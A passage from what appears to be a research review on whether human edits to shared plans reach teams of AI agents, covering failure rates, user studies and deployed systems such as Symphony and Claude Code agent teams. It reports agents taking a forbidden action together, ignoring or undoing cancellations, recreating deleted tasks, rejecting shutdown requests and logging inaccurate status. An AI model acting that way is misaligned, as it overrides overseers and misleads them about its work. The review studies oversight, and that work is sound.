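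Disobeying the task specification made up 11.8% of the failures they labelled, losing earlier context 2.8%, and ignoring another agent's input 1.9%. These are shares of all labelled failures, not the probability that an agent will disobey. If runs averaged two labelled failures each, 100 runs would contain about 24 cases of disobeying the specification. A more reliable system could have the same shares but fewer cases.

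The low figure for ignoring another agent's input is therefore only mildly reassuring. It is also weak evidence about how often agents rely on outdated information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which classifies failures among agents with private records, includes a category for relying on information that is no longer valid, and finds no equivalent in the list by Cemri and colleagues. Cemri and colleagues would probably have given some other label to an agent that worked from an old version of a plan.

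### The chance that every agent follows an edit

Even a fairly reliable agent can be part of an unreliable group. Suppose a person edits a plan that ten agents read, and each agent follows the edit with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. On average nine of them follow it, but the chance that all ten do is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

For all ten agents to follow an edit 95% of the time, each would have to follow about 99.5% of edits. The figure of 0.9 is invented and may be too high. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), single agents implemented newly requested behaviour on the first attempt 77.3% of the time. At that rate, ten independent agents would all succeed about 8% of the time. However, these agents may have failed because the programming was difficult, not because they ignored the request.

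The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Agents in a collective often run on the same model, receive similar instructions and read the same text, so a badly worded edit that confuses one of them will probably confuse the others. In the extreme case, where all ten always react alike, all of them would follow the edit 90% of the time and none would follow it the other 10%, though the average would still be nine agents.

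Real groups will usually fall between these extremes. Suppose four out of five edits are clear, and each agent follows a clear edit with a probability of 0.99. The fifth is confusing, and each agent follows it with a probability of 0.54. Each agent still follows 90% of edits on average, but all ten follow the same edit only about 72% of the time.

The results from Shen and colleagues show that agents' choices can be far from independent. Their executor, reviewer and planner all took the forbidden action in 41.6% of runs, compared with the roughly 8.5% expected if each had chosen independently at its average rate.

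A likely explanation is that each model tends to react to a given scenario in the same way every time. In the single-agent tests on one of the memory systems, 42 of the 81 combinations of model and scenario never led to the forbidden action. In the other 39, agents took it in 87% of trials. With this pattern, even if three agents had chosen independently within each combination, all three would have taken it in at least 32% of runs. That is close to the 34% the researchers observed when the executor left no note for the others. The executor's notes seem to account for much of the remaining increase to 42%.

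Using different models would probably reduce this problem but not remove it. In the scenario about exporting personal data, agents across all nine models followed the old rule in 94% of trials. Some wording misleads almost every model, so fixing the wording would help an overseer more than finding a more varied team.

### When one agent on the old plan matters

Whether all ten agents need to follow the edit depends on the work. The table compares independent agents with agents that always react alike, keeping the average at 0.9 in both cases.

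| What the edit requires | Chance if agents are independent | Chance if agents always react alike |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the ten follows it | Over 99.99% | 90% |
| At least eight of the ten follow it | 93% | 90% |
| The only two agents whose work it affects both follow it | 81% | 90% |
| All ten follow it | 35% | 90% |

Adding a task usually belongs in the first row, because one willing agent can do it. A change of style across a large set of documents may belong in the second row, because someone can correct the few documents left in the old style. The instruction to use the shared currency converter belongs in the third row if only two agents write code that handles currencies.

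Deleting task 14 is more demanding, because if all ten agents can reach the old payment module, any one of them can remove it. As the group grows, it therefore gets harder to maintain a prohibition and easier to find an agent for a new task. Software could avoid this problem by making the module's folder read-only, so that the result no longer depends on how every agent interprets the plan.

An agent still following the old plan also matters more when other agents build on its work, as with the shop's customer database. If it only produces a separate report, someone can throw the report away.

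### Central coordinators and shared task queues

If all agents take their instructions from an orchestrator, one edit may be enough. The orchestrator reads the new plan and assigns different tasks, and the other agents do not need to know that the plan has changed. Suppose the orchestrator follows an edit with a probability of 0.9, and each of ten workers independently carries out its new assignment with a probability of 0.99. The whole group then follows the edit about 81% of the time, compared with 35% if each worker interprets the edit itself and independently follows it with a probability of 0.9. But if the orchestrator ignores the edit, the whole group does too.

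A coordinator that checks other agents' work could make an edit more reliable. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of groups. According to the summary in *SPD-RAG* (2026), agents that worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centrally coordinated groups. A coordinator that knows about an edit could catch agents still following the old plan. But if the coordinator still has the old plan, it could treat work that follows the edit as a mistake and send it back.

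Without a coordinator, more depends on how each agent reads the shared record. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called DeLM, in which agents choose tasks from a shared queue and add their findings to a common log. Software prevents two agents from claiming the same task. An agent that finds a fault in another's work adds a correction as a new entry, because nobody can alter the old one. When an agent reads the log, it sees only the entries added since it last read it.

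Agents acted on changes in this shared record. In one run, two agents were adjusting the same measurements in a design for an optical device. One saw the other's claim in the log, stopped its own search and went back to a different part of the design. Agents imported shared files 5,237 times across 720 agent histories, and in 80.3% of those histories an agent later imported a revised version of a file it had already used. This is good evidence that agents often pick up one another's revisions, but it does not show what share of edits they follow, since Mao and colleagues did not report how many revisions agents missed or ignored. The agents also had a practical reason to want the newer files, and they may not have such a reason to comply when a person tells them to leave something out.

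The log has some advantages for human editing. Each agent would see a person's correction as a new entry the next time it read the log, and no agent could overwrite that entry. Corrections come after the entries they correct, so agents should be able to tell which is current more easily than in the experiment with two unmarked rules.

Other features of DeLM would make it harder for a person to remove or stop work. Agents check their finished work against the original task, and any agent can queue work that it thinks the task requires. An agent could therefore easily recreate a task that a person had deleted. Stopping an agent would not necessarily stop its work either, because if it ends its session without finishing a task, another agent that needs the result may produce it. Mao and colleagues did not test human edits, so it is unknown how often any of this would happen.

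How far an edit has to spread also depends on its type. If the software gives out tasks only from the queue, deleting an unclaimed task takes just one change, even without a coordinator. A general rule such as "keep everything the accountants use" affects tasks it does not name, so every agent has to see it and apply it to its own work. A central coordinator could apply such a rule when it assigns tasks, but workers that make their own decisions along the way would still need to know about it.

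*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system based on an older design, the blackboard, in which agents keep no private memory and communicate only through a common board. If a person changed the board, agents could not restore the old text from their own notes, although they could still work it out from the original request. Some of the agents have special roles, such as finding contradictions and maintaining the quality of the messages, and might remove or correct a human entry that came without an explanation.

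*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats central and decentralised control as the ends of a range, depending on which decisions the controller leaves to the agents. Many systems fall between the two. An overseer can apply this by asking who makes the decision that an edit is meant to change. If the orchestrator assigns tasks but each agent chooses its own method, one edit may reassign a task, but a change of method has to reach every agent that might use it.

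Developers may choose the decentralised arrangement for its speed and accuracy. On ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, two DeLM agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 93% accuracy and took 65 minutes per task. Claude Code with a main agent and subagents averaged 80% and took 139 minutes. These are the designers' own results on a small set of tasks. If the results hold more widely, developers will have a reason to remove the central agent, and a person could then no longer redirect the whole group by changing what one agent reads.

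Shared mistakes also become a problem again in larger groups. With four agents instead of two, DeLM worked faster, but its average accuracy on these tasks fell to 89%. Mao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to agents using more of one another's components, so that a fault in one component could affect several finished solutions. A person's correction would spread the same way, but it would have to reach agents that had already built on the faulty component.

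## User studies and interviews: whether people can read and edit agents' plans

Before a correction can spread through a group of agents, a person has to notice an error in the plan and write an edit that fixes it. Researchers have studied this through interviews and small experiments, where participants usually worked alone on short problems for an hour or two.

### Repairing plans shown as graphs

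He and colleagues asked 13 people at an industrial research laboratory in the United States to repair plans in AMBIPOM, their planning tool, which draws a plan as a graph. Each box is a task for one of four agents, which specialise in code, maths, web search and common sense, and each arrow carries the result of one task to another. All the participants used language models at least daily. They each worked on eight questions, such as the average number of chapters in a Harry Potter book or the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players. Each question came with a starting plan that could contain errors, and the participant had to fix the plan and run it to get the right answer.

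Participants answered four questions with the full tool and four with a basic version. The basic version let them change single boxes and arrows by hand, or describe a change in words and have a model rewrite the whole plan. With the full version, they could also merge or split tasks, by hand or with a model's help, and have a model rewrite only a selected part of the plan.

The researchers expected the full version to produce better plans, but participants reached the right answer in 33 of 52 attempts (63%) with it, compared with 37 of 52 (71%) with the basic version. A difference of four answers could easily arise by chance, so we can't tell from this study which version is better. Participants reported less mental effort when they edited the graph with the full version (3.9 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the basic version).

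He and colleagues gave each finished plan up to three points for containing the essential steps, and the averages were 2.9 with the basic version and 2.8 with the full one. These nearly complete plans still led to wrong answers about a third of the time. An agent can look up the wrong figure, or a correct figure can go to the wrong task, and a person who checks only that the plan contains the right steps will miss both errors.

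Ten of the 13 participants reviewed and edited the plan box by box before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to edit. Running first is reasonable for a question about basketball players, where a failed run only wastes time, but it would be a poor way to check a plan to convert a shop's customer database, because the first run might damage the data.

Participants also checked less as their sessions went on. At first, they often recalculated numbers and inspected the results of individual tasks, but later they tended to accept answers that looked plausible. He and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, which is likely in sessions that lasted 70 to 171 minutes. Some participants may also have been hurrying to finish, or have learned which results they could rely on. The researchers observed this decline during the sessions but did not report its size.

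They also report that trust rose during the sessions, from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7, but these figures come from different questions. Participants first rated how much they trusted language models to give accurate information, and later how much they trusted the model-assisted merging and splitting to make appropriate changes. The higher second figure doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's trust increased.

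### Changing the plan directly or asking in words

In the basic version, participants rated direct edits, which software applies exactly, as closer to their intentions than typed requests, which a model has to interpret. The ratings were 6.4 and 5.6 out of 7. Participants also rated direct edits as more effort. One participant compared asking for a revision of the whole plan to "rolling a dice".

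Even so, none of the 13 chose manual editing as their favourite method. Most asked for large changes in writing and then fixed the details by hand. Of their 178 written requests, 169 told the model what to do, such as splitting a particular task into two. The other nine described a problem and left the solution to the model. People mostly used written requests as a quicker way to make specific edits, so there was little need for the model to reinterpret them.

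Kim and colleagues found that vague requests worked much less well than detailed ones in AIPOM, the forerunner of AMBIPOM. When a multi-step arithmetic plan was missing a step, GPT-4o restored the correct structure 95% of the time after a detailed request and 27% of the time after a vague one. A person who can see that something is missing, but not exactly what, is likely to write a vague request.

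He and colleagues built a larger test of how well a model carries out requests. They damaged 200 correct plans to make 1,150 broken ones, for example by removing a task or assigning it to the wrong agent. Each broken plan came with an instruction describing the repair, which a model then made in one of several ways. The table shows how often the repaired plans gave the right answer on the maths questions, and what share of the other tasks stayed the same. The second figure covers all the questions, except for lists of edits, which the researchers tested only on the maths questions.

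| How the model revises the plan | Right answers (maths) | Other tasks left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the whole plan | 84% | 97% to 100%, depending on the repair |
| Rewrites a selected part and sees only that part | 54% | 100% |
| Rewrites a selected part but sees the whole plan | 66% | 100% |
| Writes a list of edits for software to apply | 55% | 100% |

The 55% success rate for lists of edits is too high because it leaves out 53 of the 250 maths plans, for which software could not apply the list. The results for each kind of repair imply that 109 of the other 197 plans gave the right answer. Counting the unusable lists as failures lowers the rate to 44%, compared with 84% (210 of 250) for rewriting the whole plan.

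Lists of edits failed mainly when the repair changed the plan's structure. When the repair was to reword a task, 91% of the usable lists gave the right answer, compared with 86% for rewriting the whole plan. When the repair was to add a missing task, only 27% of the usable lists did, compared with 86% for rewriting the whole plan. A new task must also be connected to the tasks before and after it, and a mistake in one edit can spoil the edits that follow.

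A model that rewrites the whole plan may change tasks the overseer didn't ask it to change. When the request was to reword one task, 1.9% of the other tasks also changed. At that rate, rewording task 9 in the online shop's thirty-task plan would change about one other task for every two requests (29 × 0.019 ≈ 0.55 per request). An overseer who had marked task 14 as stopped could lose that mark while asking for a different change, and would have to reread the whole plan to find out.

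If the model can revise only part of the plan, the rest stays unchanged, but the revised part may not fit with it. The overseer then has to check how the two fit together instead of checking the whole plan. A list of edits is easier to inspect because it shows each change separately, and it worked well for simple changes. If a plan contains decisions that must not change, it is probably safest to edit the plan directly or to let a model revise only the parts without those decisions.

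None of the benchmark's seven kinds of repair is a deletion, although deletion is one of the main ways an overseer can stop unwanted work. All of its requests also restored a plan that answered the original question, so a model that rewrites the whole plan may do well partly because it can work out what a sensible plan for that question looks like. That ability could work against a person whose edit departs from the original request, as when the shop's accountants need the old payment module.

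### What other tools let people edit

Other planning tools differ in what they let people edit. Magentic-UI is a Microsoft system for agents that use a web browser. According to He and colleagues, it and a tool called Cocoa let people add, change and remove steps in a list, while AGDebugger lets them send messages to agents and edit the agents' own messages, including the orchestrator's.

| Tool | What a person can edit | When | What researchers measured |
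|---|---|---|---|
| AMBIPOM | Tasks, connections and assigned agents | Before a run and between tasks | Right answers, completeness of plans, time and effort |
| AIPOM | The same, and the results of finished tasks | Before a run and between tasks | Flawed plans accepted, and accuracy after feedback |
| Magentic-UI | A list of steps, and the agent's actions in the browser | The list before a run, the browser at any time | Whether people completed tasks and found errors |
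| Cocoa | A list of steps | Before and during a run | Time spent on each activity, with checking output taking longest |
| AGDebugger | Messages between agents | While debugging, before a new run | How participants found faults and changed a run |

Kim and colleagues' pilot study of AIPOM is the most direct test of whether people notice a faulty plan. Participants accepted flawed plans as correct 22% of the time when they read them as text, 11% when they saw them as a graph and commented in words, and 0% when they could edit the graph directly. After their feedback, the plans led to the right answer 81%, 86% and 89% of the time, respectively. These last figures match 29, 31 and 32 out of 36, so the results may differ by only one to three plans.

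Drawing a plan as a graph seems to help people see a missing task or connection, but it may not help them tell whether an agent did a task correctly.

### Sensible plans with wrong results

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI with 12 participants each. In the first, employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and made an estimate. Half of the affected participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct figure.

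In another task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that contained only two, and the participant believed the log. An overseer who relies on status entries in a shared task list could make the same mistake.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run by asking participants whether the agent's answer was correct. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions in order, another was a short explanation with links to evidence, and the third was a list of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the answer was wrong, participants recognised this in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the explanation and 15 of 23 with the list. The comparison is rough because each format came with different questions. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

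This seems to conflict with AIPOM's results, in which graphs helped people. The results probably differ because the two studies used different kinds of errors. In AIPOM, the fault was in the plan, where a graph could show it. In Magentic-UI, an agent could follow a sensible plan but misread a web page, and a flowchart of the process would not show the mistake. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, similarly argues that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value passed to a tool.

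For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around requirements and assumptions. It helped participants find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. With this interface, participants who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. A clearer display of a shared plan could likewise make overseers feel better informed without improving their corrections.

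People are more likely to notice an error when something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a fault with no outward sign. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent faults while feeling highly confident, because they ran only general checks or misread the evidence of a fault.

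An edit that an agent overwrites or ignores is usually a silent fault of this kind. Overseers will probably miss many of these faults on their own, so software should report when an agent changes text that a person wrote.

### What developers say about planning with agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents daily. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The study is therefore a good source on the habits of experienced users at one well-funded company, but not on how common those habits are elsewhere.

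The researchers describe four forms of oversight. Developers (1) set limits and standing instructions before giving an agent any work, (2) plan the task with the agent, (3) sometimes watch it work, and (4) review the result. The interview questions partly shaped these categories, because the researchers asked what developers did before, during and after a run.

Planning with an agent took developers considerable effort. They drafted designs with it, questioned its choices and cut large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. They did this early because changing a design is easier than changing finished code. One developer wrote the most important part of the code himself when the agent kept misunderstanding what he wanted. Developers struggled most with knowing how much to spell out. An agent's plan could omit requirements that seemed obvious to them, such as security or even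 the programming language, unless they stated them.

They did not expect agents to keep to what they had agreed. One said that an agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went "on a tangent". Another had seen an agent make an important technical decision and then forget it hours later and make a different one. A third found that redirecting an agent partway through a task did not get it back on track, so he stopped it, changed the prompt and started again. Restarting eight agents that have been building on one another's work would throw away much more than restarting one, and an overseer might put up with a bad plan to avoid it.

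Yet several of the same developers read the plan closely and skipped much of the work itself, treating the plan as what Dhanorkar and colleagues call a "faithful proxy" for what the agent had done. The experiments with agents that wrote their own plans give little support for this habit, because those agents often departed from the order they had declared. The developers' agents worked on small tasks and so may have kept to their plans better, but a developer who doesn't read the work can't tell whether they did.

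Most of them rarely watched an agent as it worked, relying instead on tests and quick looks at the results. One felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers. This agreement is weak evidence if both agents read the same record, as the executor and reviewer did in the experiment with an old rule and its replacement.

### Whether current agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way developers currently build agents weakens people's ability to oversee them. Agents produce plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can review them, and they ask for one approval after another, so users approve without close attention. Users also do less of the work themselves and gradually lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake. The argument builds on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge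 described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on approvals as a sign of good work, a tired overseer's approvals will reward plans that are easy to skim. The agents would then write smoother, less informative plans that are harder to oversee.

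The user studies support the claim about attention. In AMBIPOM, people checked less as a session went on, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study of four software engineers whose engagement also fell during a task. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person described checking an agent's work at first, then leaving the work to the agent once it had done well. Another said that when busy, they might not notice they had stopped thinking about the agent's output.

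The evidence from developers is not fully independent, because Mitchell and colleagues cite the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues several times, and Samir Passi co-wrote both papers.

The claim about lost skills needs evidence gathered over months or years, which these studies of agents do not provide. One interviewee in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues described their own coding skills as "getting rusty", but nobody tested those skills. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other automated systems and other uses of AI, which makes the claim plausible but does not show how large the effect would be for people who edit agents' plans. The feedback loop through training is a hypothesis, which they present as a potential problem.

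Checking less can also be a sensible use of time. One developer approved every line of code that went into a larger system, because his colleagues relied on him to know exactly how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Checking less works as long as people can tell which work needs their attention, but the experiment with silent faults suggests that they often cannot.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better displays would not solve the problem, since people may read an explanation superficially and trust the agent more because of it. The third Magentic-UI study is consistent with this argument. AIPOM's pilot suggests that better displays do help, at least with faults that a display can make visible. The two results are compatible if better displays help people find faults in a plan but not in the work behind it.

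Several remedies that Mitchell and colleagues suggest would suit a shared plan. Overseers could write down what they expect before they read the agents' plan, so that it does not anchor their judgement. Software could show related changes together. An organisation could also plant errors to see whether overseers catch them. In a shared plan, these errors would have to appear only on the overseer's screen, because agents might otherwise act on them.

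### Longer plans and larger groups

None of these studies tested how plan length or the number of agents affects people's ability to find errors. There is reason to expect that increasing either makes errors harder to find. When He and colleagues collected faulty plans that models had produced by themselves, most faults were in the connections between tasks and the names of the values passed along them. Five tasks form 10 pairs that could depend on each other, and thirty tasks form 435. Most pairs will be unconnected, but a reader looking for a missing connection has to consider which pairs should have one. Two participants in the second Magentic-UI study found the flowchart difficult to scan for complex tasks.

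More agents also produce more work to check. If each of the shop's eight agents finishes a task every 40 minutes, the group finishes 12 tasks an hour. At three minutes per check, reviewing them takes 36 minutes of every hour. With 14 agents, it would take 63 minutes, so one person could no longer keep up. Cutting the work into smaller tasks, as the developers did, makes each check easier but increases the number of checks.

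Better models will make fewer errors, which helps overall, but the remaining errors may be harder to catch. Out of 200 plans each, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty ones and 16 that software could not read, while GPT-5 mini produced five faulty ones. A reviewer of plans like GPT-5 mini's would see about 39 good ones for every faulty one. In the AIPOM pilot, participants saw a flawed plan every time, and in the AMBIPOM study they knew their job was to make repairs. People who seldom find errors may well check less carefully, although people responsible for the result may check more carefully than volunteers do.

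The samples are too small for precise estimates. Ten of the 13 AMBIPOM participants reviewed the plan before running it, which would be consistent with a true share between about 50% and 92% if the sample were random. It was not, because the participants all came from one laboratory and knew language models well. Sessions of under three hours also can't show whether people learn over several months which entries deserve attention, or whether their checking keeps declining.

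The people who repaired plans in AMBIPOM and AIPOM had another advantage over someone overseeing a shared task list, because the agents did not rewrite the plan while people were reading it. Magentic-UI did revise its plans when it ran into problems, and three of the 12 participants in its first study asked for a clearer view of what had changed. One AMBIPOM participant made a similar request about revisions he had asked for himself.

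## Deployed agent teams: design documents, bug reports and incident investigations

In working systems, agents often rewrite the task state while people are reading it. Several developers have published manuals and engineering posts about how their systems should handle such changes. Bug reports and incident investigations cover cases where something went wrong.

### How current systems store their tasks

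Claude Code's agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default, keep a shared task list in a folder on the user's computer. One session leads the team and creates the tasks, and the other agents, called teammates, claim them. A teammate that finishes a task takes the next one that is unassigned and doesn't depend on an unfinished task. In Anthropic's manual, a task can be pending, in progress or completed, but there is no status for cancelled tasks. A person could mark an unwanted task as completed to keep teammates from claiming it, but the entry would be false, and the software would unblock any tasks that depended on it.

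To interrupt work already under way, the person has to stop the agent itself. They can select a teammate and press a key, or ask the lead to shut it down. If asked, the lead sends a shutdown request, which the teammate can reject with an explanation. A teammate that accepts finishes its current request or tool call before shutting down.

The manual also describes an automatic "plan approval" step. When the lead is in planning mode, a new teammate must send the lead a plan before changing anything. The software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without review by the lead or a separate prompt to the user. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks, but an overseer who saw that a plan was "approved" could easily assume that someone had read it.

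Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an arrangement with much less structure. Over two weeks, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into code a computer can run. They had no orchestrator, and Carlini enforced no process for managing high-level goals. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project and claimed a task by adding a text file named after it to a shared folder. If another agent had already claimed the task, git (the software that merged the copies) forced the agent to choose a different one. When it finished, the agent fetched the others' changes, submitted its own and deleted its claim.

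Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, also started with a shared file. Agents of equal rank read what the others were doing, claimed tasks and updated their status. A lock was meant to let only one agent write at a time. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or wrote to the file without taking it. An agent that skipped the lock could have overwritten a person's correction. Waiting for the lock also slowed twenty agents to the pace of two or three. Cursor then tried rejecting any write based on an outdated copy, much like the version check that Liu, Chen and colleagues tested. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

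Cursor eventually gave up the shared file. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a final design in which a planning agent divides the project into tasks and can hand part of it to other planners. Each worker receives one task, knows nothing about the wider project, and sends a written report to the planner that requested the work. In an earlier version, a single agent both planned and assigned the work, so it didn't need to write its plan down, and a person would have had no plan to edit. Agents in that version kept a notes file, but Cursor wanted them to rewrite it often instead of adding to it, so a person's correction might not have lasted long.

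Symphony, the OpenAI system that assigns work according to ticket statuses, is the most strongly enforced of these designs. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) explains how Symphony runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from Linear, a service where teams keep their tasks as tickets. The table compares Symphony with the two other systems that keep a shared record.

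| System | Who can change the record | When a change is noticed | Locks | Does a new status stop work under way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code agent teams | The lead, teammates and the user | When a teammate next looks for a task | One agent per task; dependent tasks wait | No; the user has to stop the agent |
| Carlini's compiler project | Agents, and anyone who can write to the repository | When an agent fetches the others' changes, after doing its work | One claim file per task | No |
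| Symphony | People and agents, through Linear | When the software checks Linear, every 30 seconds by default | One agent per ticket; blocked tickets wait | Yes |

The Cursor team steered its agents mainly by changing their initial instructions between runs. The agents were supposed to build a web browser from scratch, but they used some outside code libraries that they could have written themselves. For a later run, the team listed the libraries that agents must not use, which Lin says corrected the problem. This supports the idea that explicitly banning something works better than not mentioning it, although the team made other changes to the project at the same time.

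Nobody intervened during the week-long main run. At its peak, the system saved about 1,000 sets of changes an hour, too many for a person to review as they arrived. There was also no shared plan to read, so a person would have had to learn what the group was doing from its logs and code.

Many planning tools for individual developers don't let people edit a plan directly either. In *Chopin*, Cieślak and Appleton (2026) complain that most tools only let the user accept or reject a finished plan. A user who wants to change one point has to describe the change in a chat box and hope that the agent makes it. They were presenting a prototype meant to solve this problem, so they had a reason to emphasise it. Their description also doesn't fit every tool, since Cursor's editor lets users change a plan's text.

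### A cancelled task in Symphony

Symphony's specification is detailed enough to follow a cancellation step by step. Suppose the online shop's thirty tasks are tickets in Linear, and an agent is working on ticket 14, the removal of the old payment module. A person changes the ticket's status to "Cancelled", and then:

1. At its next check, Symphony asks Linear for the status of every ticket that has an agent. With checks every 30 seconds, the average wait is 15 seconds.
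2. Symphony finds that ticket 14 has a final status. By default, the final statuses are "Closed", "Cancelled", "Duplicate" and "Done".
3. It terminates the agent working on the ticket and deletes that agent's working folder.
4. It looks for other tickets to start. It passes over ticket 14, because only "Todo" and "In Progress" count as active.

No model has to read or interpret the change. In the earlier example, where agents reread their list only between tasks, the average wait was 20 minutes.

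A cancellation can still fail to stop an agent or to undo all of its work. If Linear does not respond, Symphony keeps its agents running and tries again at the next check. A brief network fault therefore does not stop all the work, but during a long outage nobody could cancel anything through the tickets. Deleting the working folder also does not undo changes the agent has already submitted to the shared code, so a person would have to reverse those separately.

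Cancelling one ticket can also start work on another. Symphony holds back a "Todo" ticket until all the tickets blocking it have reached a final status, which can be "Cancelled". Suppose ticket 15 is "delete the data that only the old payment module uses", and it is blocked by ticket 14. If the person cancels ticket 14 to save the module, ticket 15 becomes eligible to start, and an agent could delete the refund data that the accountants need. To prevent this, the person would have to cancel both tickets, starting with ticket 15.

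The agents can edit tickets too. Symphony only reads Linear, and it is usually the agents that change statuses, add comments and create tickets, following rules that each team writes. Unless those rules or the agents' permissions prevent it, an agent could move ticket 14 back to "Todo", and Symphony would assign it again. Agents at OpenAI also create tickets for further work they notice, and other agents pick up many of these. An agent working on a nearby part of the shop might create one called "remove unused payment code". Symphony would treat this as a new task, although it is the same work that the person cancelled.

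Rewording a ticket has a much weaker effect than cancelling it. Symphony sends the ticket's full text when it starts an agent. If the ticket is still active when the agent finishes a stretch of work, called a turn, Symphony prompts it to continue but doesn't resend the ticket. By default, an agent can have 20 turns of up to an hour each before a new session begins, so it could work from the old wording for up to 20 hours unless it looked up the ticket itself.

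The specification implies a way to deliver new wording sooner. If the person moves the ticket to a status that is neither active nor final, such as "Human Review", Symphony stops the agent but keeps its folder. Once the agent has stopped, the person can move the ticket back to "Todo", and Symphony will start a new session with the current text. The new session would still begin with the half-finished work in the folder, including any notes based on the old wording.

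Changes to a team's general instructions have a similar limit. Symphony rereads the instructions file when someone edits it and uses the new version for later sessions, but it doesn't have to restart agents that are already running. A new rule such as "keep everything the accountants use" could therefore reach none of the agents that were running when the person wrote it.

All of this is intended behaviour. The specification is a draft that other developers are supposed to build their own versions from, and those versions may differ or contain faults. Kotliarskyi and colleagues do not report how often cancellations worked at OpenAI. They acknowledge that assigning work by ticket meant they could no longer correct agents continually during a task, and that agents sometimes produced something that was not at all what they wanted. They also found that giving agents a fixed step for each status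 was too rigid, and moved towards giving them objectives. The software still enforces the statuses, but more now depends on how agents interpret a ticket's text.

### The same cancellation without enforcement

In Carlini's project, the shared folder listed the tasks that agents had claimed, so a person who deleted an entry to cancel a task could cause a second agent to start it. If a person deleted the claim for "remove the old payment module", the agent doing that work would probably not notice until it had finished, and another agent might see that the task was unclaimed and start it too. Leaving a permanent claim in the folder would be a better way to cancel the task, as long as no agent decided that the claim was abandoned and deleted it.

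However, a claim on a task would not remove the reason to do it. Carlini left each agent to decide what to do, and it usually chose the "next most obvious" problem, which in the earlier stages was often a failing test. The tests therefore largely served as a task list, and a person who wanted agents to drop a task would have had to change the test that made it look necessary.

Carlini corrected the agents in much the same way. Near the end of the project, they often broke existing features when they added new ones, so he set up automatic checks to prevent this. In the online shop, a check that rejected any change removing the old payment module would protect the module even from agents that never read the plan, as long as their work had to pass the check.

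Claude Code's agent teams allow a design between these two. A user can set a script to run whenever an agent creates a task or marks one as complete, and the script can block the change and send the agent an explanation. A script that rejected new tasks mentioning the payment module would make it harder for agents to restore task 14. But it could miss a reworded task, and it would not stop an agent from removing the module as part of other work.

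### A corrected file path that agents ignored

In *Models ignore manual plan edits*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user of the company's editor reported that agents did not follow an edited plan. The plan called for agents to fetch some documentation and save it in particular folders, but the folder paths were wrong, so the user corrected them. The user then started a separate agent in a side chat, gave it the full plan, and asked it to carry out just one item. That agent saved the documents under the old paths. The user said that the main agent ignored such edits too, both when it carried out a plan and when it revised one.

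There are at least three possible explanations:

- **A stale copy.** The editor may have saved the correction in one place and given agents the plan from another. This would explain why even a newly started agent used the old paths.
- **Surviving context.** The main agent may have had the old paths earlier in its conversation, from when it wrote the plan. This is less likely for the separate agent, unless the editor passed on part of that conversation.
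- **Model habit.** If the old paths were the usual places for such files, the model might have chosen them again. But the separate agent would have had to do this with the corrected paths in front of it.

A reply in the thread, apparently from Cursor's staff, supports the explanation that the agents used a stale copy of the plan. It called the problem a known issue and said that manual edits "don't always sync correctly" when agents carry out or change a plan. It also suggested keeping plans in ordinary text files outside the editor's planning feature. Neither the user nor the person who replied provided a log of what the agents received, so the other explanations remain possible.

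An investigator would need the exact text sent to the model to tell whether an agent used an old folder name out of habit or because the name had reached it from somewhere. Folder names that nobody would guess would also help. Suppose a plan first names a folder "k7-docs" and a person changes it to "m2-docs". If a new agent still uses "k7-docs", the old name must have reached it, because an agent cannot choose such a name out of habit.

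How much old context survives depends on whether the scaffold summarises a long conversation and lets the same agent continue, or starts a new agent from written notes. Anthropic found that one of its older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, needed such fresh starts to do well on long tasks. A fresh start would also remove the earlier conversation as a source of the old paths, but the new agent would depend heavily on the notes, so a person would have to make sure they contained the corrected paths.

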